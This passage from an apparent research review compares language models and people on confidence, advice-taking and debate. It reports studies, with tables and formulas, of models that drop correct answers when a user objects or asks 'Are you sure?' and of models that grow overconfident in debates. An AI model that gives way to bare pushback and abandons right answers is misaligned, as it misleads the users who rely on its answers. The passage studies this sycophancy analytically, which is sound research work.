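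Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that an essay in the context is enough to shift the model's ratings, even if the model did not write it. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conditions they supplied the essay in the user's message. Ratings of Putin moved towards the essay's position in every condition.

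This is strong evidence against dissonance as an explanation of the basic shift. It is weaker evidence about ownership, because the shift could occur in both conditions and still be larger for the model's own essays, and the letter does not report a test of that difference. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, so their data do not cover the effect of choice. Their general objection to that study is that small changes in a prompt often have odd effects on a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues had not shown "freely choose" to be an exception.

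In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence in the letter.

An experimenter could separate the effect of offering a choice from the effect of the essay by swapping essays between conditions, which is impossible with people. The experimenter would put an essay that GPT-4o wrote on command, unchanged, into a conversation that offered a choice, and vice versa. If the ratings still depended on whether the conversation offered a choice, differences between the essays could not be the cause. Repeating the test with many polite and blunt phrasings of both the offer and the command would show whether the model responds to having a choice or to the tone of the request.

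## What happens when an answer is challenged

Users report that language models sometimes repeat a mistake several times and sometimes drop a correct answer as soon as someone objects. The same model can do both. Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged depends on how confident it is in the answer and how much weight it gives the challenge, and both can be too high.

Kumaran and colleagues measured both in the two-turn latitude experiment, where a fictitious adviser agreed or disagreed with the model's first answer, which the model either could or couldn't see. To tell whether a model reacted too strongly to the adviser, they had to work out how strongly it should react.

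### How much an adviser should count

Their standard was an ideal Bayesian observer, a calculated benchmark that combines prior confidence and advice exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose a model has confidence p in its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has probability p(1 − a), or the model is wrong and the adviser right, which has probability (1 − p)a. The model's new confidence should be the first probability as a share of the two together:

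new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If the model starts at 80% and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall 17 points to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 90%.

Kumaran and colleagues report that when Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden from it, the model changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as much after supporting advice. In the example, opposing advice would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the other option. Supporting advice would raise its confidence to 91%, close to the ideal 90%.

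This example only illustrates an average. The researchers calculated the ratio separately for each question, and on some questions it could not have been as high as 2.58. For instance, when an adviser who is always right disagrees with an answer, the ideal confidence in that answer is zero, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.

Confidence of 80% also has less room to rise than to fall, which could exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of advice. Log-odds avoid this problem, because advice of a given accuracy should shift them by the same amount in either direction. Measured this way, the model in the example moves about 2.3 times as far as it should after opposing advice and 1.1 times as far as it should after supporting advice, so most of the contrast remains.

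### An adviser no better than chance

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged. An ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer from it and looked for the confidence at which it switched half the time after opposing advice.

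| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Below these levels Gemma nearly always gave way, and above them it soon became hard to move.

The first row is the most informative because the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50% and described that as random chance. With a better adviser, Gemma might have given the advice too much weight because it overestimated the adviser's accuracy. The table's confidence figures are temperature-scaled, and a scaled confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 98%. Without advice, Gemma should therefore have repeated its answer about 98% of the time, provided that the second prompt had no other effect. With the advice, it did so 50% of the time.

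One possible cause is that mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Telling a model only that B was one of the listed options moved it towards B at least half as far as telling it that a professor had said the answer was B. This could help explain why Gemma gave way to a useless adviser. It does not explain why opposing advice had so much more effect than supporting advice, since both kinds named an option.

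### Two biases that can cancel

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer after opposing advice less than half as often when its first answer was visible as when it was hidden. On average, its final confidence in that first answer was 0.30 below the ideal when the answer was hidden and 0.086 above the ideal when it was visible.

Gemma overreacted to opposing advice even when its earlier answer was visible. Without advice, showing the model its answer raised its confidence by 21 points. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted this increase from the results with opposing advice and found that the remaining change in confidence was 2.0 times the ideal.

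In the worked example, a drop twice the ideal size takes confidence from 80% to 46%. Adding back the 21 points for the visible answer gives 67%, close to the ideal 63%. This calculation is not a test, because it assumes that a visible answer adds the same amount whatever the advice. It does show how two large errors can produce a nearly correct result, though without advice nothing offsets the 21 points.

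How well the errors cancel depends on the model.

| Model | Change after opposing advice, relative to ideal (answer hidden) | Change after supporting advice, relative to ideal (answer hidden) | Final confidence minus ideal after opposing advice: hidden, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.095 | −0.300, +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.338, +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.312, −0.250 |

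Gemma 3 27B overreacted the most when its answer was hidden, but its confidence was almost exactly right on average when the answer was visible. GPT-4o lowered its confidence far too readily in both conditions.

### How people use advice

Research on people has mostly found the opposite error. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the number of calories in an orange, then learns someone else's estimate and may revise their own. Researchers can measure how much the advice counted as

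weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a woman first estimates 60 calories, hears an estimate of 100 and settles on 70, she has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Averaging the two estimates would give it a weight of 0.5.

Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) uses the term "egocentric discounting" for giving other people's opinions too little weight. The later paper *Seeking advice* calls this the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. It adds that averaging is usually the most successful strategy, but that people combine their own estimate with the advice only some of the time.

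People also respond too little to the number of opinions they receive. Yaniv (2012) describes earlier work in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight. People may discount others' opinions because they know the reasons for their own but not for anyone else's.

Discounting advice may be more sensible than laboratory results suggest. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can be harmful. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), how much people discount advice depends on their prior knowledge, their uncertainty, the adviser's apparent expertise and the stakes.

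People remember their first estimate, so the fairer comparison is with models that could see their first answer. When the answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B lost slightly too little confidence after opposing advice, erring in the same direction as people. GPT-4o lost far too much, which clearly sets it apart from people, whereas Gemma showed a contrast with them only when its first answer was hidden.

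The tasks differ too. People in these experiments usually adjusted a numerical estimate and had to judge the adviser's quality for themselves, whereas the models chose between two options and were told the adviser's accuracy. Giving people the latitude questions and the same fictitious advice, including advice labelled 50% accurate, would allow a direct comparison with the models in the visible condition.

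### "Are you sure?"

In ordinary conversations, people who challenge an answer rarely give a figure for their own accuracy, and often just ask, "Are you sure?" In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants and traced it partly to human raters who prefer agreement, according to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026). *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports another experiment from that period, in which asking only "Are you sure?" led ten models to change an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks.

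Newer results vary widely between models. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) tested 42 models that answer questions about images. On average, they dropped 20.0% of their right answers at the first request to reconsider and another 15.8% at the second, before anyone had suggested a false answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an objection with no content changed 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's reliably correct answers, 10.7% of a Mistral model's and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's.

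Changing an answer after a bare objection is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose users object to 20% of wrong answers but only 5% of right ones. A model with 80% confidence in its answer has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, and after an objection these should become

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.05 / 0.20) = 1 to 1

so its confidence should fall to 50%. In most of the experiments, the objection comes whether the answer is right or wrong, which makes it worthless as evidence, but the model has no way of knowing that. To judge whether a model responds sensibly, researchers therefore need to count the wrong answers it corrects as well as the right ones it drops.

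In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged the answers of four small open models. Each model first chose one of four options without writing out its reasoning. It then received the user message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. The questions came from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
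|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

(The changes of −1.3 and −1.2 points were not statistically significant.)

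With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected far more wrong answers, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. The overall effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the first accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers dropped,

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge raises a model's accuracy only if a is below c / (c + k), where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it drops. Qwen3-4B with long replies started with 66% right, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and dropped 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 ≈ 0.057). OLMo-2-7B corrected wrong answers on the ARC questions at nearly three times the rate at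 which it dropped right ones, but its accuracy fell slightly because it started with 76.6% right, above its break-even point of 74.2%.

The objection may have contributed little to these gains. The models had given their first answers without written reasoning, so the reply was their first chance to work through the question. A neutral request to explain the answer before confirming it might have improved accuracy as much. The experiment did not include that comparison, so it cannot show that the challenge caused the gains. It does show that a challenge need not reduce accuracy when the model can reason in writing.

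Tran found that asking again corrected almost nothing. Among 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, further requests to answer again corrected two and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. The follow-up messages asked for brief answers, which left the models little room to reason. The questions also had short factual answers, and reasoning may not help with a fact that a model never learned. The 81 errors were harder to correct than errors in general because the model had already been asked to answer again once and was still wrong.

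### When sycophancy explains a change of answer

Sycophancy alone does not explain some of the results, because it would move a model towards the user's view whether that view was right or wrong. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason, it changed 43.2% of its wrong answers to the right one. Even if it had dropped every wrong answer and picked another at random, only a third of its new answers would have been right, so it must have reconsidered the questions to some extent.

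A model can also adopt an answer it has read when there is no person to agree with. In Tran's experiments, models corrected many errors when the user stated the correct answer, and adding that the model was wrong made little difference. A sentence retrieved from a document corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% under the study's main scoring method if it did not.

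Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain their results. They would expect sycophantic models to give too much weight to both agreement and disagreement, but the models they tested gave too much weight only to opposing advice. They also note that confident models resisted advice more, and that models were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it.

The last of these points is the strongest, because a tendency to agree with others cannot explain why confidence rises when there is no advice. The other two are weaker. Sycophancy might appear mainly in disagreements, since a model that already has the answer its adviser recommends has nothing to concede. It might also not be strong enough to overcome high confidence. The adviser in the experiment was another language model, so giving way to it was not agreement with the user in the usual sense. But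 Kumaran and colleagues accept that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to other agents as well, and suggest testing models without that training.

Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison using bare objections, testing open models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could measure mostly kept their correct answers. Every further-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. This is good evidence that giving way in conversation is largely a learned habit. Sycophancy is a reasonable name for it when the user offers neither a reason nor another answer.

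But the habit was already present after the first stage of further training, in which models learn from example replies, so preference ratings may not be its main source. Later training on preferences reduced it in the Tülu-3 models and increased it in OLMo-2.

A model can also agree with a user in words without changing its answer. OLMo-2-7B began 80% of its full-length replies to Lee's MMLU questions by conceding to the user, but it dropped only 19.7% of its right answers.

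Measures that reward a model for never changing its answer can count stubbornness as resistance to sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of SYCON Bench, which repeats pushback over several rounds but never gives the model a valid reason to change. Lee saw this stubbornness when using activation steering on Qwen3-4B. Without room to reason, the steered model no longer dropped any right answers, but it also corrected only 1.5% of wrong ones, down from 13.8%.

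Among the newest commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 1.77 in Anthropic's automated audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that the audit defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so these scores don't measure how often either model drops a correct answer under pressure.

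### What decides between defence and surrender

Yao and colleagues separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. They call the model's advantage for its own answer over the suggested one the gap, and the amount a suggestion takes away from it the push:

gap = ln(probability of own answer) − ln(probability of suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

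The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A gap of 3, for example, means the model gives its own answer about 20 times the probability of the suggested one. A push of 2 leaves the model's own answer 2.7 times as probable as the suggested one, and a push of 4 makes the suggested answer more probable.

A suggestion placed before the question shifted each model by roughly similar amounts whether the model was certain or uncertain, but the gap it had to close was several times larger for the answers the model was most confident in, so those answers were harder to change. Further training increased the typical gap by a factor of about 2 to 20, although accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. The trained models could therefore look more stubborn than their base models even though suggestions shifted them just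 as much, and the larger gap protected their wrong answers as much as their right ones.

That protection was much weaker in conversation. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, where X was a wrong option, the further-trained models switched to X on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched to X on 61% to 100% of those questions. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter.

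This result seems to conflict with the finding that a visible answer helps a model resist advice, possibly because the two studies changed different things. Kumaran and colleagues kept the advice in the second turn and changed only whether the model could see its first answer. Yao and colleagues moved the suggestion from the question to the user's reply, where it also contradicted the model. The visible answer may still have helped the models resist, but not enough to outweigh the effect of the contradiction.

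Models also do not hold equally to every earlier answer shown in the conversation. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven commercial models to judge moral dilemmas and analysed ten of them in most comparisons. In one test, they put a verdict in the conversation that the model had given less often than the opposite one. Nine of the ten models tended to return to their usual verdict, almost regardless of what the user said next. Researchers who looked only at such cases could mistake this return for deference to the user.

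How far a model shifts also depends on who objects. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, a user who insisted on an answer generally shifted models further towards it than a professor who had stated it. The sources had nearly the same order of influence in base models as in their further-trained versions, so the user's greater influence does not come only from training as an assistant. Further training mostly increased the differences between sources.

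The form of the objection affects models differently. Huang and Zhang compared a user who stated the opposite view fairly confidently with one who mildly disputed the answer without stating a view. They measured how much more often each model changed its verdict than in an otherwise identical conversation without the user's comment.

| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
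|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

How easily a model changed its verdict in response to opinions was almost unrelated to how easily it did so in response to disputes, with an average rank correlation of −0.01 across the ten models. A single sycophancy score would hide this. Huang and Zhang did not treat the dilemmas' consensus verdicts as correct answers, so the figures measure how easily the models changed their verdicts, not how often they made mistakes.

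Uncertainty mattered here too. Both kinds of comment had effects nearly 40 points larger when a model's repeated verdicts on a dilemma were divided than when they all agreed. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its verdicts did not shift even on dilemmas where they were divided.

### Debates in which both sides grow more confident

In a debate, a model has to argue against the other view, whereas in the experiments so far it could accept it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) describes 60 debates on public policy between ten models from 2024 and 2025. The two models in each debate each wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100.

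Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must average 50%. The models' estimates of their own chances averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning.

The average confidence of the two sides should have stayed at 50%, even if one debater had good reason to become more confident, for example after a weak reply from its opponent. Instead, it was 23 points too high at the start and 33 points too high at the end. This conclusion does not depend on who won, which matters because the AI judges often disagreed about the winner.

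The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves, with these results:

| Debate | Confidence after opening speech | Confidence after closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model, told they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Two copies, with both estimates made public | 63.5% | 74.2% |

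Telling the models the correct probability removed the initial overconfidence on average, but confidence still rose by 7 points.

Prasad and Nguyen describe the increase as a failure to respond to opposing arguments, but the timing of the estimates complicates this reading. Each model gave its estimates just after writing a speech and before reading its opponent's speech from the same round. By the closing estimate it had read two of its opponent's speeches, but the most recent text before each estimate always favoured its own side. An estimate requested just after the opponent's speech might have been lower. The timing may explain the overconfidence, but this is still a calibration failure, because a calibrated model would allow for the timing and expect its opponent to have written a good speech too.

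The instructions probably contributed as well. They assigned each model a side, told it to quote and answer its opponent's claims, and never invited it to change its position. When the researchers asked models to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when the opponent was another copy of the same model, reduced the rise to 6.7 points.

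People overestimate their chances in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied much more than the models' opening estimates, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. The comparison doesn't show whether people also become more confident as a debate goes on.

The debates don't show whether confidence rose because the speeches were the models' own or because they had to argue for one side. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a finished transcript to a new copy of the model. In one condition, the prompt would say that the model had written one side's speeches, and in the other that it was a spectator. If confidence in that side were high only in the first condition, being told that it wrote the speeches would be enough to produce the bias.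 If confidence were high in neither, having to argue for one side would be the more likely cause.

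## What the likenesses show about how models think

When people and language models make the same kind of mistake, it is tempting to conclude that they make it for the same reason. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Language models show a certain pattern. For example, they become more confident in an answer once they have given it.
2. In people, a certain process produces that pattern, such as a wish to be consistent.
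3. Therefore, language models have that process too.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because some other process could produce the pattern in models. How far the pattern supports the conclusion depends on how likely it would be without the human process:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × P(pattern | human process) / P(pattern | some other process)

Suppose the pattern is 95% likely if models share the human process. If it is 90% likely even when they don't, seeing it multiplies the odds that they share the process by only 1.06. If that second probability is 10% instead, the odds go up by a factor of 9.5.

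The premise that models are overconfident holds only for some models and tasks. Most models overestimated their scores, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score on general trivia. "Overconfidence" also covers three errors that, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, do not share one underlying cause. A model may therefore overestimate its score as people do without being too certain of its beliefs, as people are.

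The premise about people is often the weaker one, because psychologists disagree about what causes the behaviour in people. Random error can explain much of the hard-easy effect without any motive, and self-perception theory competes with cognitive dissonance theory. Dorst argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023) that even rational people can be miscalibrated. Researchers should therefore work out how much miscalibration to expect from a rational person, and of what kind, before they call any of it a bias. Steyvers and Peters add that confidence that looks too high or too low can be the best policy for some goals, such as avoiding confident errors above all else.

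### Four claims of rising strength

The statement that models think like people can mean at least four things.

The most modest claim is that models and people show the same pattern of behaviour. It needs evidence that both produce similar results on the same task, with the same measure of confidence.

A stronger claim is that models and people respond to experimental changes in the same way. Two systems that behave alike in one condition often differ in another. To support the claim, researchers therefore have to vary the same thing for models and people, such as who gave the earlier answer, and find that the effect grows or shrinks similarly in both.

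People and models perform the same computation if they reach their answers by the same steps, even if different physical parts carry out those steps. Matching answers are not enough to show this. Two children may both say that 7 × 8 is 56, one from memory and the other by adding. To support the claim, researchers would need a formula that predicts the behaviour of both people and models in new conditions better than rival formulas do. They would also need evidence from inside each system that the proposed steps take place.

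The strongest claim is that models have the same motives or experiences as people, such as wanting to be consistent or feeling sure. Researchers can ask people about their feelings and vary what is at stake for them. A model's description of its feelings is much weaker evidence, because the model learned from text in which people describe theirs. There is no agreed test for whether a model has such motives or feelings. Even in people, an estimate of reliability may be distinct from the feeling that goes with it, and a model could have the estimate without the feeling. *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness* (Olawole-Scott and Yon, 2023) describes theories in which the mind estimates how precise its sensory signals are and builds feelings of confidence from those estimates.

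### A weather forecaster with no mind

Imagine a simple program that predicts every evening whether it will rain the next day. It is right 80% of the time on average, but some days are easier to predict than others. A sensor estimates each day's chance of a correct prediction, and half of the variation in its readings is random noise. The engineer therefore makes the program move every reading halfway towards the average:

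confidence = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × sensor reading

This is the formula from the earlier example of the hard-easy effect, with a sensor reading in place of accuracy. The program is therefore overconfident on hard days and underconfident on easy ones, although it has no overall bias. It is also well calibrated, since about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence come true. If the engineer removed the correction, the program would be overconfident whenever its readings were high.

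A program with a noisy sensor can show the hard-easy effect without having any pride to protect, so the effect alone cannot establish that a model or a person has a motive or a feeling. Models and people still show the same pattern, and they may also respond alike to experimental changes. Researchers could test this by making questions vaguer, which should increase the effect in both, as a noisier sensor would in the program.

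People, models and the rain-forecasting program may all combine an unreliable signal with an average. But since a program that forecasts rain can do this too, sharing the computation with people does not make models especially human.

The forecaster's overall overconfidence is zero, whereas the eleven models studied by Michael and colleagues were 9 points overconfident. A sensor that always read too high would make the forecaster overconfident overall, again without a motive. The forecaster also has no access to its earlier forecasts, so it has no bearing on why models defend their earlier answers.

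### Overprecision in any thinker that can be wrong

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes that overprecision, or being too certain, comes from neglecting the many ways one could be wrong. The theory does not assume that thinkers wish to look competent, so it could apply to machines as well as people.

A simple calculation shows how neglect could raise confidence. Suppose a question has five possible answers and that, given what a person knows, their probabilities are 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If she considers all five, she should be 40% confident in the best one. If only the first three occur to her, her confidence will be

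0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 50%

and if only the first two do, it will be 67%.

Some results from models fit this. Llama-3-70B was better calibrated on expert physics questions when the prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each, which made it list alternatives. However, the model got most of those questions wrong, so anything that lowered its confidence would have improved its calibration. A stricter test would supply the missing alternatives and check whether confidence falls by the amount the calculation predicts.

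Base models are a problem for the idea that every fallible thinker is overprecise, because they make many mistakes, yet their token probabilities are often well calibrated. Defenders of the idea could reply that a base model gives some probability to every option and so neglects none of them. They could also say that base models do not think, but if they exclude systems for being well calibrated, the idea risks being true by definition.

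Researchers can also test for overprecision without asking for a confidence figure. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports an experiment in which people estimated uncertain quantities and erring in one direction had worse consequences than erring in the other. For example, a traveller who will miss her train if she underestimates the journey time should allow more extra time the less she knows about the route. Participants adjusted their estimates too little, given how much they actually knew. The same task would show whether models also leave too small a margin, and the result would not depend on how they write about confidence.

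### A stubborn character

A language model might be asked to continue a play in which Harold, who never admits a mistake, has said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and his niece has told him that it is Canberra. A good next line would have Harold insist that he is certain. A psychologist who read only his lines would record a wrong answer, high confidence and resistance to advice. But if the next line were the niece's, the same model would have her argue for Canberra.

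A chatbot works by continuing a dialogue in which one speaker is an assistant. On the role-play view, the confidence and stubbornness in the assistant's lines belong to that character. Those lines therefore don't establish that the model has a motive or an experience. Nor does "I'm 95% sure" establish that the model has made that estimate, unless other evidence connects the two.

A model that predicts Harold well will make him react as such a man would, so models and people could still show the same pattern and respond to changes in the same way. They could also be doing the same computation. To write lines for a character who is good at arithmetic, a model has to get the sums right, and it may do so by calculating. Similarly, to predict how a careful person weighs advice, the model may have to weigh the advice too.

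Models' confidence changes with the character they are told to play, as it should if confidence belongs to the character. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models to think as rational investors raised the share of choices made with more than 90% confidence by about 7 percentage points, while telling them to think as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 6. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training on first-person reactions lowered the stated confidence of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by 1.3 to 2.5 points on a scale from 1 to 9. If the training also instilled beliefs, as the title claims, it becomes hard to distinguish playing a character from having a disposition.

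The role does not determine everything about a model's confidence. The steering experiments showed that the confidence figure Gemma 3 27B stated depended on an internal assessment of the particular answer. The role-play view can also explain opposite results, by calling the character stubborn when a model keeps its answer and timid when it gives way. The view makes a prediction only if researchers specify the character before the experiment.

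### Biases copied from human text

Another explanation is that models picked up human habits from their training text. Vandeventer and colleagues argue this about expressions of confidence. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and a Qwen model from 2024 copy people.

Researchers described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a sure amount in one of them. They were more likely to take the sure amount when it was in the currency people preferred, though less so when this cost them more. In another version, the models still favoured Tenits after learning only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same.

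The researchers also gave the models scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In these papers, losses weighed on average 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as much as gains. The models' own loss aversion followed the figure in the paper they had read, although the papers described loss aversion as a bias. But the researchers had instructed the models in the prompt to answer using only the information provided, so following the paper was a reasonable reading of the task.

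Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of prospect theory, which describes how people depart from rational choice, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. The researchers suggest that too much information got in the way. Copying could also explain the result, including why so many of the new answers matched people's mistakes.

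These experiments show that models can pick up a bias from text in the prompt, which makes it plausible that they also do so from training text. Copying would explain why people and models show the same pattern, even if they don't share a motive. It explains the differences between them less well. People usually give advice too little weight, but several models gave opposing advice too much, which they would not have learned by imitating ordinary human behaviour.

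### Self-consistency as a shared strategy

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that brains and language models share a basic computational strategy, in which they put consistency with earlier choices ahead of updating their beliefs correctly. The researchers draw on Stocker and Simoncelli's theory that, after making a decision, people reason as if the rejected option were impossible. They add that this simplifies planning when people can seldom undo their actions.

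Taken literally, the theory does not fit Gemma 3 12B. If the model treated the rejected option as impossible, it would be 100% confident in its first answer, and only an adviser who was never wrong could change its mind. Such advisers appeared in one-sixth of the trials. But Gemma dropped its visible answer in 39% of all trials with opposing advice, so it must often have followed advisers who could be wrong.

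A softer version does better. It treats a visible answer as extra evidence that raises confidence by a limited amount. But a simple tendency to repeat nearby text could have the same effect, although the attribution results show that the label on the answer matters.

The strategy helps people because once they commit to one option, they no longer have to keep the other in mind. This reason does not obviously apply to models, since Gemma calculates a probability for both letters whether or not it has already answered.

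Researchers could test whether people and models use the same computation by giving both the same task. They could ask whether a city lies north or south of a certain latitude, then ask for the city's exact latitude. Stocker and Simoncelli's formula predicts that the estimate will move away from the latitude in the first question, and by how much at each level of uncertainty. The researchers could also repeat the test on the models with the north-or-south answer hidden.

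### Judging one's own thinking

Steyvers and Peters list several likenesses between people and models in metacognition, the ability to monitor and judge one's own thinking. Training can improve confidence judgments in both. Models can also predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's, which some researchers take as a sign that models have privileged access to their own workings, similar to human introspection. But this advantage might arise simply because the model making the prediction is the same as the one being predicted.

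The main difference Steyvers and Peters describe is in how confidence arises. Human confidence is thought to depend on a second-order representation, a separate assessment of the internal information that led to a choice. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not form one unless a prompt asks for it or their design includes it. They also report that, when interpreting a speaker's uncertain statement, models are worse than people at keeping their own beliefs separate from the speaker's.

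The steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B, published after their paper, count against part of this, because the model had assessed its answer before the request for a confidence rating appeared. It is less clear whether that assessment was second-order, since it might have been a by-product of processing the question and answer together. Metacognition, as psychologists understand it, requires an internal signal about an answer, but such a signal is not sufficient for metacognition.

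### Likeness that varies with the task and the model

If models shared a general human way of thinking, they should resemble people across many tasks. Bini and colleagues asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sixteen questions from classic psychology experiments, repeating each question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether to gamble, and ten were about beliefs, such as the probability of an event.

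One preference question has two versions. In one, a person has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, she has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or equal chances of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount when the question is about gains and gamble when it is about losses. The researchers called a model's answers human-like if they were irrational in the same way as most people's.

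| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Older models showed less of this contrast. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to only two belief questions. Newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs. Newer models also had more human-like preferences, but the increase with model size was not statistically significant.

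The researchers suggest that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find correct beliefs, but they did not test this. The contrast could also come from textbooks, which give the correct answer to a probability puzzle but often report what most people chose when they discuss gambles.

Calling a model's answer human-like because most people gave it also hides differences in how much answers vary. If 65% of people and 100% of a model's runs choose the same option, the model's answer still counts as human-like.

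In another of their tests, which looked at the response to an experimental change, models saw a chart of a series and forecast its next values. Each value was the previous one multiplied by a number ρ, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated ρ about correctly when they forecast one step ahead, but made the same error as people when they forecast five steps ahead. When the prompt explained how the series worked, they made that error one step ahead as well, whereas the same explanation had made no difference to people.

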